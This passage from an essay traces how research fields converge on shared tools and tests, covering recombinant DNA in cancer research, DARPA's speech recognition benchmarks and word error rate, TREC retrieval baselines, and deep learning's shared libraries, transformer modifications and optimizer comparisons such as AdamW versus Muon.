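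The displacement also affected people outside the laboratories. *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science*, which discusses her later book on the subject, criticizes her for leaving out cancer patients and taking no moral position on how some kinds of cancer research become priorities. Even if her explanation of why scientists joined is right, it does not show that their choices served people with cancer.

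### New findings and new methods

A field that rewards new findings gives researchers credit for what they learn, whichever tools they use. Two laboratories can clone different genes with the same procedure and both get full credit for what they find. If their colleagues gave credit only for new ways of cloning, the second laboratory to use a procedure would get no credit for its work.

One way to tell the rewards apart is to ask whether a researcher would lose credit by doing the same work with a standard tool. The student who moved from immunology to oncogenes lost no credit this way and probably gained some, since biologists were more willing to believe results from established molecular techniques. The developers of GPU-BLAST would have lost all the credit, because their program was their result. Oncogene research also fits Collins's account of agreement. Once biologists had found oncogenes,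 DeVita wanted to know what switched them on and off, and researchers could study that with the techniques they already had.

Berg and Mertz (2010) argue in *Personal Reflections on the Origins and Emergence of Recombinant DNA Technology* that the tools and procedures behind recombinant DNA were not revolutionary in themselves, and that biology changed because people applied them in new ways. So biologists gave great credit for a new method made largely from existing parts, the sort of work one ICLR reviewer dismissed as "procedural integration".

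Rewards for a method can also favor convergence if they grow with the number of users. Stanford and the University of California patented the cloning technique and, according to NHGRI, the genome institute of the NIH, eventually earned more than $100 million from over 200 licensees. This income gave them a reason to want as many laboratories as possible to use the same technique. By contrast, a paper that earns credit for being new counts toward its author's next job even if nobody else ever uses the method.

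However, royalties do not necessarily reach everyone who did the work. Janet Mertz helped develop the early methods as a graduate student, but the patents went to more senior scientists, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

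## Speech recognition: a funder makes everyone take the same test

Cancer researchers took up recombinant DNA largely because it helped them make publishable discoveries. Speech recognition researchers, who write programs that turn recorded speech into text, came to share a test because their funder required one. When it did, the field had been short of American government money for most of fifteen years.

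### Pierce's letter and the lost funding

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, asked in a letter to an acoustics journal why anyone was working on speech recognition. In the letter's abstract, reproduced by the engineers' association IEEE (2021), he granted that the subject was glamorous and had attracted funds, but called the results "less glamorous".

*Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises Pierce's main argument. A native speaker of English can follow a conversation on a noisy train that a fluent foreigner can't, although the same sounds reach both. People must therefore guess much of what they hear from what they already know, and a machine would need something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language to do the same. Pierce also complained that all the money and time had produced no basic, clear and certain knowledge. Researchers built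 recognisers and gained experience, but he did not think their work counted as experiment.

Bell Labs stopped its own speech recognition research. According to Furui, it resumed only several years later, when Itakura, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, arrived on secondment. Koch and Peterson say Pierce's criticism left little interest in funding computational work on language from 1970 to 1986, apart from one programme in the early 1970s.

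The letter alone may not explain the shortage of government money, and the shortage did not affect every group. IBM started a speech group with its own money in the early 1970s. Jelinek (2009), who was offered the job of running it, recalled that IBM feared computers might soon become so powerful that customers would not need better ones. By the late 1980s, IBM was estimating the probabilities of word sequences from about 250 million words of text. Its funding let the statistical approach develop while government money was scarce.

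### The common task

In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager at DARPA with a small budget, proposed a competition. As Koch and Peterson describe it, every group would build a program for the same task and test it on recordings not used in developing it. The group whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and all the competitors would have to disclose their methods. The disclosure rule addressed Pierce's complaint about knowledge, since a good score would come with an explanation that other groups could use. DARPA called this the Common Task Framework. Researchers called the contests "bake-offs", and later "benchmarks".

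Church and Hestness write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019) that no other sort of programme could have been funded in America at the time. They credit another manager, Charles Wayne, with restarting the funding, and Koch and Peterson say he organised the first contest in 1987. But AI Magazine (2020) dates Wayne's first period at DARPA to 1988–1992, and DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, names Sears as the manager. Wayne came from the National Security Agency, which sent people to the workshop, so he may have been involved before he changed jobs. People who were there seem to remember the two managers' work as the work of one.

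The naval task, called Resource Management, had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The engineering company BBN wrote sentences that an officer might say to a computer about ships, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a government institute now called NIST, chose which recordings to use as the test.

### How to count a wrong word

The usual measure is word error rate. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with what the speaker really said, in whatever way gives the lowest total penalty, and counts three kinds of mistake. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra one. Then

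word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

Suppose a speaker says the eight words "show all ships in the Bering Strait now", and the program prints "show tall ships in Bering Strait right now". The program substituted "tall" for "all", deleted "the" and inserted "right". That makes three errors in eight words, an error rate of 37.5%. Its makers could instead have reported 75% correct, because it got six of the eight words right, but that figure ignores the insertion. With enough insertions, the error rate can exceed 100%.

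Even this simple count required agreement on many details. BBN's program treated "San Diego" as two words, while the official word list treated it as one. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, records that "max" for "maximum" counted as an error, as did a missing "the", although neither was likely to mislead anyone. He also reports a flaw in the alignment, found by Melvyn Hunt, a Canadian researcher. When a recogniser is very bad, some of its random words match the right ones by luck, and the program miscounts other mistakes. In one simulation, the true deletion rate was 26.9%, but the scoring program found 0.16%. For a recogniser that got 96% of words right, the estimates were accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point.

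The rules about grammar mattered more. A recogniser makes fewer mistakes if its builders tell it which words can follow which. Without this help, the program had to choose among roughly 1,000 words at each point. A list of permitted word pairs cut the effective number of choices to about 60, and a grammar built from the patterns that BBN had used to write the sentences cut it to 10. *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues at BBN, 1989) reports that errors rose roughly with the square root of the effective number of choices. By that rule, a program with 20% errors and no grammar would have about 5% with the word pairs and 2% with the patterns. A group could therefore have appeared ten times better just by choosing its grammar. To prevent this, from June 1988 every group had to report one result with no grammar and one with the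 same list of word pairs.

### The contests of 1987 and 1988

The dispute was about how much a program should learn from data and how much experts should write into it. At Carnegie Mellon, Raj Reddy's team had a system called ANGEL that relied on knowledge of phonetics. In one component, over 150 hand-written rules expanded a dictionary of pronunciations to cover the ways people really talk. One rule allowed the end of "Columbia" to be pronounced as one syllable or two.

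BBN used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the product of a series of states that the program can't observe. The word "ship" has a state for each of its three sounds, and each state has some chance of producing a given snippet of audio and some chance of moving to the next state. The program estimates these chances from recordings, then looks for the words most likely to have produced a new recording. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a blurred sound has a probability of 0.03 if the word is "chip" and 0.02 if it is "ship", but that at that point in a naval sentence "chip" has a probability of 0.01 and "ship" 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.0003 for "chip" and 0.002 for "ship", so the program chooses "ship". This is a crude version of what Pierce's native speaker does on the train.

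According to Koch and Peterson, the two systems competed in 1987 and the hidden Markov model narrowly won, to general surprise. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and this time the statistical approach decisively beat the rule-based one. Their informants included John Makhoul, who was on the winning side, having helped build BBN's system.

The official notes from the time suggest that the first contest was a weak comparison of the systems. According to Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, each site could use its own scoring software. BBN's system was speaker-dependent, meaning that it was trained and tested on the same speaker (Paul, *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*). It was tested on 25 sentences from each of four people. Carnegie Mellon's system was speaker-independent and was tested on ten sentences from each of ten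 people whose voices it had not been trained on. Carnegie Mellon also reported about a month after BBN. Although the recordings were new to the programs, both groups had the full list of sentences from which NBS had drawn the test, and in some cases had fitted their grammars to it.

Chance could also explain a small margin. Each test contained only about 830 words. If two equally good systems each got about 10% of words wrong on average, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 3 percentage points between their scores, even before allowing for some speakers being harder to understand than others.

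The comparison became fairer in stages. By October 1987 NBS had written standard scoring software, and 100 of the test sentences were the same for speaker-dependent and speaker-independent systems. But NBS had also included in the speaker-dependent test 40 sentences on which BBN had made mistakes in March, which put BBN at a disadvantage. In June 1988, for the first time, every system was tested on the same 300 sentences. Before that test, researchers from several groups met and agreed to train the speaker-independent systems on the same 72 speakers, leaving out anyone whose voice was in the test.

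Pallett's notes don't name the June entrants or give their scores, so they neither confirm nor contradict the decisive defeat. They do show that Carnegie Mellon had reported results in April 1988 for a different system, Sphinx, which was built on hidden Markov models. The university most closely identified with rule-based methods had therefore started moving to statistical ones before the contest that supposedly settled the matter. The sample outputs that the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) distributes for October 1989 come from BBN's system and Sphinx, both statistical.

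### Why measurement worked where argument had not

Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s. Makhoul told Koch and Peterson that linguists who cared about theory used to dismiss the models as "dumb engineering". The debate had no natural end because one side wanted to explain speech and the other wanted a working program. DARPA ended it by funding only working programs, so linguists could still think the models explained nothing, but their opinion no longer affected who was ahead.

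The test also gave researchers more reason to copy each other. A referee may mark down a paper for using somebody else's method, but a borrowed method can lower the error rate as much as an original one. Schwartz and colleagues at BBN were surprised to find that their system did best with a single pronunciation for each word. They suggested this to Carnegie Mellon, where Sphinx had been using many, and report that its performance "improved dramatically" when the team removed the extras. BBN probably would not have helped its main rival if only the winner of the next round were going to be funded. However, this is BBN's account, and researchers who met twice a year might have exchanged such advice without any rule about disclosure.

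A talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) makes a similar point about the whole programme. DARPA began the common tasks as insurance against fraud, but their main effects may have been to help newcomers enter the field and to speed up communication. A small group did not have to record its own speakers or persuade others that its own test was fair.

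Someone still had to maintain the common test. BBN, Carnegie Mellon, Texas Instruments and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory each had scoring software, and NBS staff wrote a program that combined the best features of the four. The academic versions of BLAST were not merged in this way, but NBS was paid to do the work and was not competing. The groups that gave up their own scoring programs also lost no credit they wanted, since their reputations depended on their recognisers.

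### Common data, then common software

The recordings remained available after the contests ended. The Linguistic Data Consortium, founded in 1992, began to distribute this kind of material to anyone who bought a copy or became a member. A laboratory that had never dealt with DARPA could then train a recogniser on the same speech as BBN and compare the results.

Shared software took longer. In 1989 Steve Young's group at Cambridge University began writing HTK, the Hidden Markov Model Toolkit, which contained programs for training the models, running them on new speech and scoring the output. A student with HTK could start from a working recogniser and change one part. Cambridge used it for its entries in the American tests, which opened to foreign groups in 1992. A company sold HTK for part of the 1990s. Cambridge gave it away from 2000, but the licence did not let users pass it on.

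The Kaldi toolkit, released in 2011, had a licence that let people modify and redistribute the code. It came with "recipes", scripts that build a complete recogniser from a named set of recordings and report its error rate. A recipe is useful only if other people have the same recordings and accept the same measure, so here the common test made it easier to share software. Recipes also let contributors add something visible without splitting off a rival toolkit.

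The order of events fits the idea that shared tests lead to shared tools, but doesn't prove it. Almost everyone was using hidden Markov models by the time HTK spread, and a toolkit for a method is much more useful when the field has already agreed on that method. If five approaches had scored equally well on the 1988 test, a toolkit for one of them might have served only a fifth of the field.

### The test, the money and faster computers

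DARPA introduced the test and the new money together, so we can't separate their effects from the dates alone. An earlier speech understanding programme, run from 1971 to 1976 by ARPA (DARPA's earlier name), offers some evidence. A history hosted by the Saras Institute lists it among the early uses of quantitative evaluation. Researchers therefore had both money and numerical targets in the 1970s, yet the argument over rules and statistics continued. One difference is that the groups in that programme worked on different subjects with their own recordings, so nobody could compare their scores directly. This suggests that money and measurement are not enough without common data.

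Winning was less closely tied to funding than Koch and Peterson suggest when they describe the grant as the prize. DARPA did not simply give everything to each year's winner. BBN's contract ran from April 1985 to July 1989, so it had funding two years before the first test, and Carnegie Mellon kept taking part after its supposed defeat. The money did get groups to take the test, and it presumably made them worry about doing badly.

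Computing power probably decided which side won. Makhoul thought that earlier computers had been too slow, and digital data too scarce, to train models with so many parameters. *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988) describes training BBN's system on 28 minutes of recorded speech from each of eight people. Computers were still slow in March 1987, when the systems took half an hour to recognize three to five sentences that visitors read aloud. The same contest in 1972 might well have favored the rule-based systems, and DARPA might then have drawn the wrong lesson from a fair test.

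IBM's experience also suggests that the field might have ended up with hidden Markov models anyway as computers improved, since IBM had pursued statistical methods for years without a DARPA contest. If so, the common task made researchers notice the change sooner and at about the same time. Mark Liberman, a linguist who took part in DARPA's language programmes from the mid-1980s, and Charles Wayne wrote a history of these programmes. In AI Magazine's summary of it, they credit the common task, clear targets, steady funding, larger datasets and faster machines. Both helped to run or supply the programmes, but their list seems about right.

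### What researchers objected to

One of Liberman's colleagues complained that being tested in this way was "like being in first grade again". DARPA chose the problem, broke it into tasks and decided what counted as success, and Koch and Peterson see this as a real loss of autonomy for researchers. The researchers kept some influence over the details. In the summer of 1986 Pallett took his draft procedures to five of the groups, and they persuaded the organisers to use a smaller test when the original 1,200 sentences proved unnecessary. But researchers could not expect DARPA to pay them for explaining how people understand speech.

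That drawback was real. The history at the Saras Institute contrasts large improvements in speech recognition with a smaller gain in knowledge of how humans recognize speech. Whether this matters depends on the field's purpose. Someone who wanted dictation software got most of what they wanted, but Pierce, who had asked for basic knowledge, might have been only half satisfied.

A test can also give misleading results. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists common complaints, including that researchers game the measure and gradually fit their programs to the test data. Pallett had seen the second problem in 1987. He allowed groups to rerun the test sentences with different settings, but noted that this amounted to training on the test and limited the test's later use. NBS kept other recordings back for this reason. BBN also found that the sentences were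 narrow. Its tightest grammar could not handle any of the sentence patterns held out from the same collection. A more general version covered 65% of them, but it allowed many more possible words at each point.

The objection about small, safe steps is harder to assess. Suppose a well-tuned system has an error rate of 8%, while an untested idea starts at 12% but might reach 4% after three years' work. With a test every few months, a researcher who tries the new idea will do badly on several tests, so she has reason to reduce the 8% to 7.8% instead. In the 1990s Levinson, in *Speech recognition technology*, disputed his colleagues' view that incremental improvements would bring machines up to human performance. He thought the gap was far too large for that, and that the field needed a revolution in its thinking and more basic research.

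Neural networks later replaced hidden Markov models, which gives some support to Levinson. But established tests showed researchers that the networks were better. A common test may discourage people from trying a risky approach but help it spread once it works.

### Text retrieval: common tests without common progress

Text retrieval, or finding documents that answer a query, adopted shared tests soon afterwards. In 1992 NIST started a yearly conference called TREC, which supplied a large collection of documents, a set of queries and human judgments of which documents were relevant. Its main "ad hoc" task ran until 1999, and researchers kept using the old collections after that.

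In 2009 Armstrong, Moffat, Webber and Zobel published *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, a review of results on TREC collections in papers from two leading conferences, going back to 1998. Dozens of the papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones. Ten successive 10% gains would have raised the best score to about 2.6 times its starting value, but Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence that the best scores had risen at all.

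Most of the papers had compared their new method with a weak baseline, often one that scored below the median system from the original TREC round. Only a handful of the experiments beat the best automatic system from that round. Suppose the best old system scores 0.30. A researcher adds her idea to a simple program that scores 0.20, gets 0.22 and truthfully reports a 10% gain, and then the next researcher starts from 0.20 again.

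A simple baseline makes it easier to see what a single change does, and some of these ideas may also have improved a stronger system. But the authors had seldom checked, even though the data and the measure were already shared and the old scores were public. DARPA's speech groups had to run their systems at about the same time on sentences that NBS had picked, so their results appeared next to those of their strongest rivals. In retrieval, after the yearly contest ended, authors chose their own opponents, and referees looking for a new method accepted those choices.

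## Deep learning: a few common tools amid constant claims of novelty

Papers on deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, often compare new methods with weak baselines, as the text retrieval papers did. Most researchers in the field have still settled on the same tools. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the rise of deep learning to December 2012, when the creators of a network called AlexNet presented its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The field's main conferences reward new methods. If such rewards were enough to stop researchers from sharing tools, they should have done so here.

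Nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer, an architecture, or arrangement of network layers, that Google researchers introduced in 2017. When Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) compared training methods at NVIDIA in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, they used transformers with 8 and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also used a 72-billion-parameter hybrid that mixes transformer layers with a newer kind called Mamba. Such hybrids show that the architecture is still changing, but they keep much of the transformer.

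Most researchers write their programs with one library, PyTorch. A 2024 Linux Foundation survey put its adoption for training models at 63%, though the foundation hosts PyTorch and so has an interest in its success.

Researchers also favor a small number of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) lists more than a hundred optimizers, fifteen of which received over 96% of the mentions in the titles and abstracts of preprints in 2020. Mentions don't directly measure use, but Khona and colleagues still describe Adam and its close relatives as the most common choice for training language models.

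### Why companies maintain the libraries

To train a network, a program has to work out how a small change in each parameter would change the network's error. Researchers once derived the formulas for this by hand whenever they tried a new architecture. Theano, which Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal began in 2007, derived them automatically. Caffe, from Berkeley, followed in 2013 and was fast for image recognition, but adding a new kind of layer took more work than in Theano.

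Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch in early 2017. That September, the Montreal group announced that it would stop developing Theano because companies were now backing strong alternatives. In 2018, Facebook merged Caffe's successor into PyTorch.

Early versions of TensorFlow made users lay out a whole computation before running any of it. PyTorch ran each line immediately, so researchers could debug their code as they would any other program. In The Gradient in October 2019, Horace He counted conference papers that mentioned either library. PyTorch was in the minority in 2018, but in 2019 it accounted for 69% of these papers at the main computer vision conference and over 75% at the main natural language processing conference.

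Money alone can't explain why most researchers left Google's TensorFlow for PyTorch, because Google had plenty of it. Researchers also switched faster than one might expect if they were locked in. They often start a project with new code, which makes it a convenient time to change libraries. Once popular papers came with PyTorch code, anyone who wanted to build on that code had a reason to use PyTorch too.

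Company money matters more for upkeep, which university groups struggle to provide because students leave and grants end. Meta uses PyTorch in its own products, and chip makers want it to run well on their chips, much as Apple wanted BLAST to run well on its computers. In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation whose first board included AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The engineers these companies pay to maintain PyTorch don't need citations to keep their jobs.

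A shared library also makes new methods easier to produce. A student can now change an architecture in a few lines of code, and PyTorch computes the gradients automatically, so convergence on shared software has probably increased the number of published methods.

### Few changes to the transformer carry over

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why people still used nearly the original transformer after three years of published improvements. They rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one codebase at Google and trained each version on the same text with the same settings. Their baseline had 223 million parameters. They tested the models on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

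Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase Narang and colleagues used. One minor change, SwiGLU, replaces a simple formula inside each layer. It lowered the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 1.838 to 1.789 without adding parameters or slowing training.

To check whether they had rebuilt the changes incorrectly, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all of them confirmed that the new versions were right. The team also tried to improve one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 configurations. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the 2.182 that the ordinary transformer had reached after the same amount of training.

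They concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the code or task for which their inventors developed them. They had not tuned the settings for each change, and argued that a really useful one should work without such tuning. This standard favors the old design, because researchers have had years to find settings that suit it. They did not list another possible explanation, that some of the original papers had compared the changes with weak baselines.

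The pattern has lasted. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues, working at the Chinese company Tencent, tested 19 other changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each model on 12 tests of language and reasoning. The baseline averaged 48.3%, and three runs of it that differed only in their random starting points and data order ranged from 48.2% to 48.5%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two changes helped and five did harm. The larger gain was 0.9 percentage points. Models with the other helpful change failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

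Even the two successes are uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues estimated the random variation from only three runs. They also did not tune each change, so they may have missed some good ideas. For example, a design called hyper-connections lowered the average by 2 points in their tests and failed to train at the larger size, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lists a constrained version of it among the main features of its V4 models.

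Some small changes have become part of the common architecture. Narang and colleagues tested SwiGLU as an improvement, and Zhao and colleagues later used it in the baseline that other changes had to beat. Academic improvements to BLAST rarely became part of the standard tool. One difference is that nobody owns the transformer, so a company can use SwiGLU without asking maintainers to take on more code. SwiGLU also kept its name, and people still cite its paper, so its inventor did not lose credit when others adopted it.

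### How a poorly tuned baseline helps a new optimizer

Optimizers show the effect of tuning most clearly. During training, the program computes a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction to move that parameter and how strongly the error would respond. The simplest optimizer moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. A parameter with a gradient of 10 therefore moves a hundred times as far as one with a gradient of 0.1, so the first may move too far or the second not far enough.

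Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, corrects for this. For each parameter it keeps a running average of the gradient, *m*, and another of the squared gradient, *v*. It then moves the parameter by

learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradients stay at 10 and 0.1, *m*/√*v* is about 1 for both parameters, and both move by the learning rate. A later version, AdamW, also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

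The user has to choose the learning rate. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the model overshoots. Suppose a researcher compares a new optimizer with AdamW. She copies AdamW's learning rate from an old paper, and AdamW needs 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) to reach a certain loss. She tries 20 learning rates for her own optimizer, and the best one needs 5 billion, so she reports that her optimizer is twice as fast. If she had also tried 20 learning rates for AdamW, it might have needed only 5.5 billion, and her optimizer would have been only 1.1 times as fast. Every number in her paper can be correct, and rerunning her code will give the same results.

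She can do this without being dishonest. She knows her own method well and wants it to work, while tuning AdamW takes computing time and makes her result look worse. Referees may let the comparison pass, as they did in text retrieval.

### Comparisons with more equal tuning

Schmidt and colleagues compared fifteen popular optimizers, none of which they had invented. They tested each one on eight problems, with four learning-rate schedules and four tuning budgets, which ranged from a single run with default settings to 75 trial runs. That made 1,920 combinations and 53,760 training runs.

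Schmidt and colleagues found that no optimizer was consistently best. Adam remained a strong choice, and newer methods did not reliably beat it. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as carefully tuning one. They concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and called for methods that differ more from existing ones. They did not test transformers, though, and their problems were small enough to run on one graphics card in a few hours.

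These results suggest that Adam dominated for so long because researchers had little to gain from switching. Switching optimizers is easy, and colleagues don't need to use the same one, but researchers shared knowledge of which settings worked with Adam, which would have made an equally good rival less attractive.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) attributed stalled progress to the lack of a convincing standard test. It introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark to time how quickly each optimizer reached a target on several problems, using the same hardware. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues report the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. In the main contest, entrants could specify a range of settings, but it had to be the same for every problem. The organisers drew five settings from the range,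 kept the fastest, and repeated the procedure five times. They also tested the entries on altered versions of the problems, to catch optimizers that suited only the published ones.

The winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained models about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a version of AdamW called NAdamW. It was the fastest on only two of the eight problems and won because it did well on most of them. In a second contest, for optimizers that users don't have to tune, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8%. A common test therefore identified real improvements, but scoring the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics cards each, or more than five years on one such machine.

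Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined claims that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe, which several papers had used for their baselines, could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately. Starting from settings like those in each optimizer's original paper, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and stopped when no change helped. The best settings differed a lot between optimizers. For example, Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with 0.1, so giving every optimizer the same settings would have been unfair. A full search was impractical for the larger models, so they predicted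 good settings for those from the smaller ones.

No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best, including Muon and Soap, were about 1.3 times as fast on small models but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the models' average scores on other tests were also nearly the same, at 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon. Wen and colleagues predicted by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

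Baselines were sometimes weak even when the inventors of a new method had tuned them. Sophia's developers, who had described it as twice as fast as AdamW, did tune AdamW's learning rate. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. When Wen and colleagues tested Sophia with properly shuffled text, it gave no significant speed-up on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

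Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time and found that two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference in results to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues had used much smaller batches in their most carefully tuned experiments. Even careful testers can therefore disagree about which optimizer is best, because that depends on how the model will be trained.

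### The adoption of Muon

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in a 2024 blog post, after using it to set records in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Unlike Adam, which rescales each parameter separately, Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix, the table of numbers by which the layer multiplies its inputs.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its running average of gradients is a matrix with rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). This matrix gives (2, 2) for inputs that rise together, (1, 1), but only (0.2, −0.2) for inputs that move in opposite directions, (1, −1). If the gradients are steady, Adam turns all four numbers into 1. The new matrix still gives (2, 2) for the first pair but gives (0, 0) for the second, so the update no longer contains the weaker pattern. Muon makes the two patterns equally strong, which here gives a matrix with rows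 (1, 0) and (0, 1). In practice it approximates this with repeated matrix multiplication.

In their study, Wen and colleagues could name one notable large model trained with a version of Muon, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. DeepSeek has since adopted Muon for the vast majority of weight matrices in V4, but keeps AdamW for a few parts, such as the layer that turns words into numbers (*DeepSeek V4 Arch Train*, 2026).

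Khona and colleagues found that Muon and a version of Soap consistently beat AdamW on models with up to 72 billion parameters, which contradicts the prediction that Muon's advantage would vanish by 7 billion. They used batches of up to 100 million tokens, and AdamW got worse at the largest batch sizes while the others did not. Large batches let a company spread training over more chips, so Muon may be worth adopting even if it only slightly reduces the amount of training text needed. But Khona and colleagues set the learning rates with a rule that kept the optimizers' steps about the same size, instead of searching for the best rate for each one. Wen and colleagues had warned about this kind of shortcut, so AdamW may have been somewhat better than it looked.

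Companies also had to do a lot of engineering before they could use Muon at this scale. AdamW handles each parameter separately, so programmers can split a layer across any number of chips, whereas Muon needs the whole matrix. Khona and colleagues wrote software that gives each chip whole layers, and released it with a library containing all the optimizers they had compared. NVIDIA paid for consolidation work that would have earned an academic little credit. It sells chips for training models, so it benefits when more people can train on many of them.

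Muon's success shows that researchers can leave a dominant tool when the gain is large enough. It has also led to a new round of variants. Khona and colleagues list ten, including Muon+, Muon++, AdaMuon and NorMuon. *HTMuon* (2026) reports beating Muon, AdaMuon and NorMuon, but on language models with at most 350 million parameters. Wen and colleagues had found that speed-ups look largest at that scale. *Monarch-Muon* (2026) added another variant in October.

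Some inventors now use stricter tests. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) follows the procedure of Wen and colleagues on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. Its two variants keep the settings already tuned for Muon, and one of them adds one more setting. A neutral comparison can therefore improve later papers without reducing their number. It even reduces the work needed to publish a new variant, since the inventor no longer has to tune the baseline.

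### Monoculture or merit

Koch and Peterson attribute deep learning's dominance to how researchers measured progress. Benchmarks like DARPA's spread from speech to the rest of machine learning and rewarded accuracy above all else. Neural networks became more accurate with more data and computing power, which technology companies had in large amounts. Researchers who needed the highest score to publish then had good reason to work on neural networks too.

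Koch and Peterson's evidence of a monoculture includes the decline of rival methods. According to the summary in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), several approaches faded quickly after about 2014, including support vector machines, which separate categories with the widest possible margin, and Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on each other. Koch and Peterson argue that the safest choice for a researcher became "incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". This is compatible with the complaint that the field has too many new methods, because a researcher can publish another variant of Muon without questioning whether neural networks are the right approach.

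One explanation for deep learning's success is that it worked better. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet failed to name the right object within five guesses on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Its inventors, at the University of Toronto, trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, so they did not need a company's resources. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that many colleagues looked down on deep learning until it got striking results on a benchmark they understood. By his account, the benchmark helped an unpopular approach overcome the established ones.

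Deep learning has also spread to fields where researchers don't have to beat a machine learning benchmark. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015 deep learning has grown faster than overall scientific output in all four broad domains of research. Fashion may explain some of this growth, as it did with oncogenes. The study also finds that logistic regression, an older statistical method, remains well established in medicine, where researchers often want to know how much each factor contributes to a disease. This supports part of Koch and Peterson's argument by suggesting that other methods survive where people value something besides accurate prediction.

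The two explanations are compatible. AlexNet's results are a good reason to think that deep learning would have become important under any reasonable system of evaluation. The emphasis on accuracy better explains why so many researchers abandoned the alternatives. Koch and Peterson's history can't show how those alternatives would have done with the same money and computing power, and they may have failed partly because of their own limits.

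The harm done by the monoculture is also hard to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* lists harms that Koch attributes to the pursuit of scale, including violations of privacy and copyright, emotional harm to underpaid data workers, and high energy use. For research, the main risk is the one Kitcher described with his chemists. If neural networks turn out to be poorly suited to some important problem, few people will have kept working on another approach.

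### Shared datasets and easy reproduction

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster (2021) used data from the website Papers With Code to study which datasets machine learning papers used to test methods between 2015 and 2020. Within the communities working on particular tasks, papers increasingly relied on fewer datasets, many of them taken from other tasks. More than half of all recorded uses were of datasets introduced by just twelve institutions.

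Flaws in a common dataset affect the work of everyone who uses it. If most papers on recognising objects use photographs from the same few countries, the field may not notice that its methods do badly elsewhere. Shared datasets also give a few universities and companies a great deal of influence over which problems other researchers work on, even though nobody chose them for that role in the way that DARPA chose its speech tasks.

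The statistician David Donoho gives a more favorable account in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). He attributes the speed of recent progress to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share their data, share code that others can run, and compete on a common task with an agreed score. Someone can then download a leading method, check its score, change one part, and find out within a day whether the change helped. Donoho expects any field that adopts all three practices to speed up in the same way.

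His argument explains why sharing software and tests can be worthwhile even if methods keep multiplying. But easy reproduction does not guarantee a fair comparison. Anyone could rerun a paper's comparison with a poorly tuned AdamW and get the published speed-up again. Wen and colleagues found the problem through thorough tuning, which is far from frictionless and used computing time partly supplied by Google. Most university groups also can't retrain a 72-billion-parameter model to check a result, even if they have the code.

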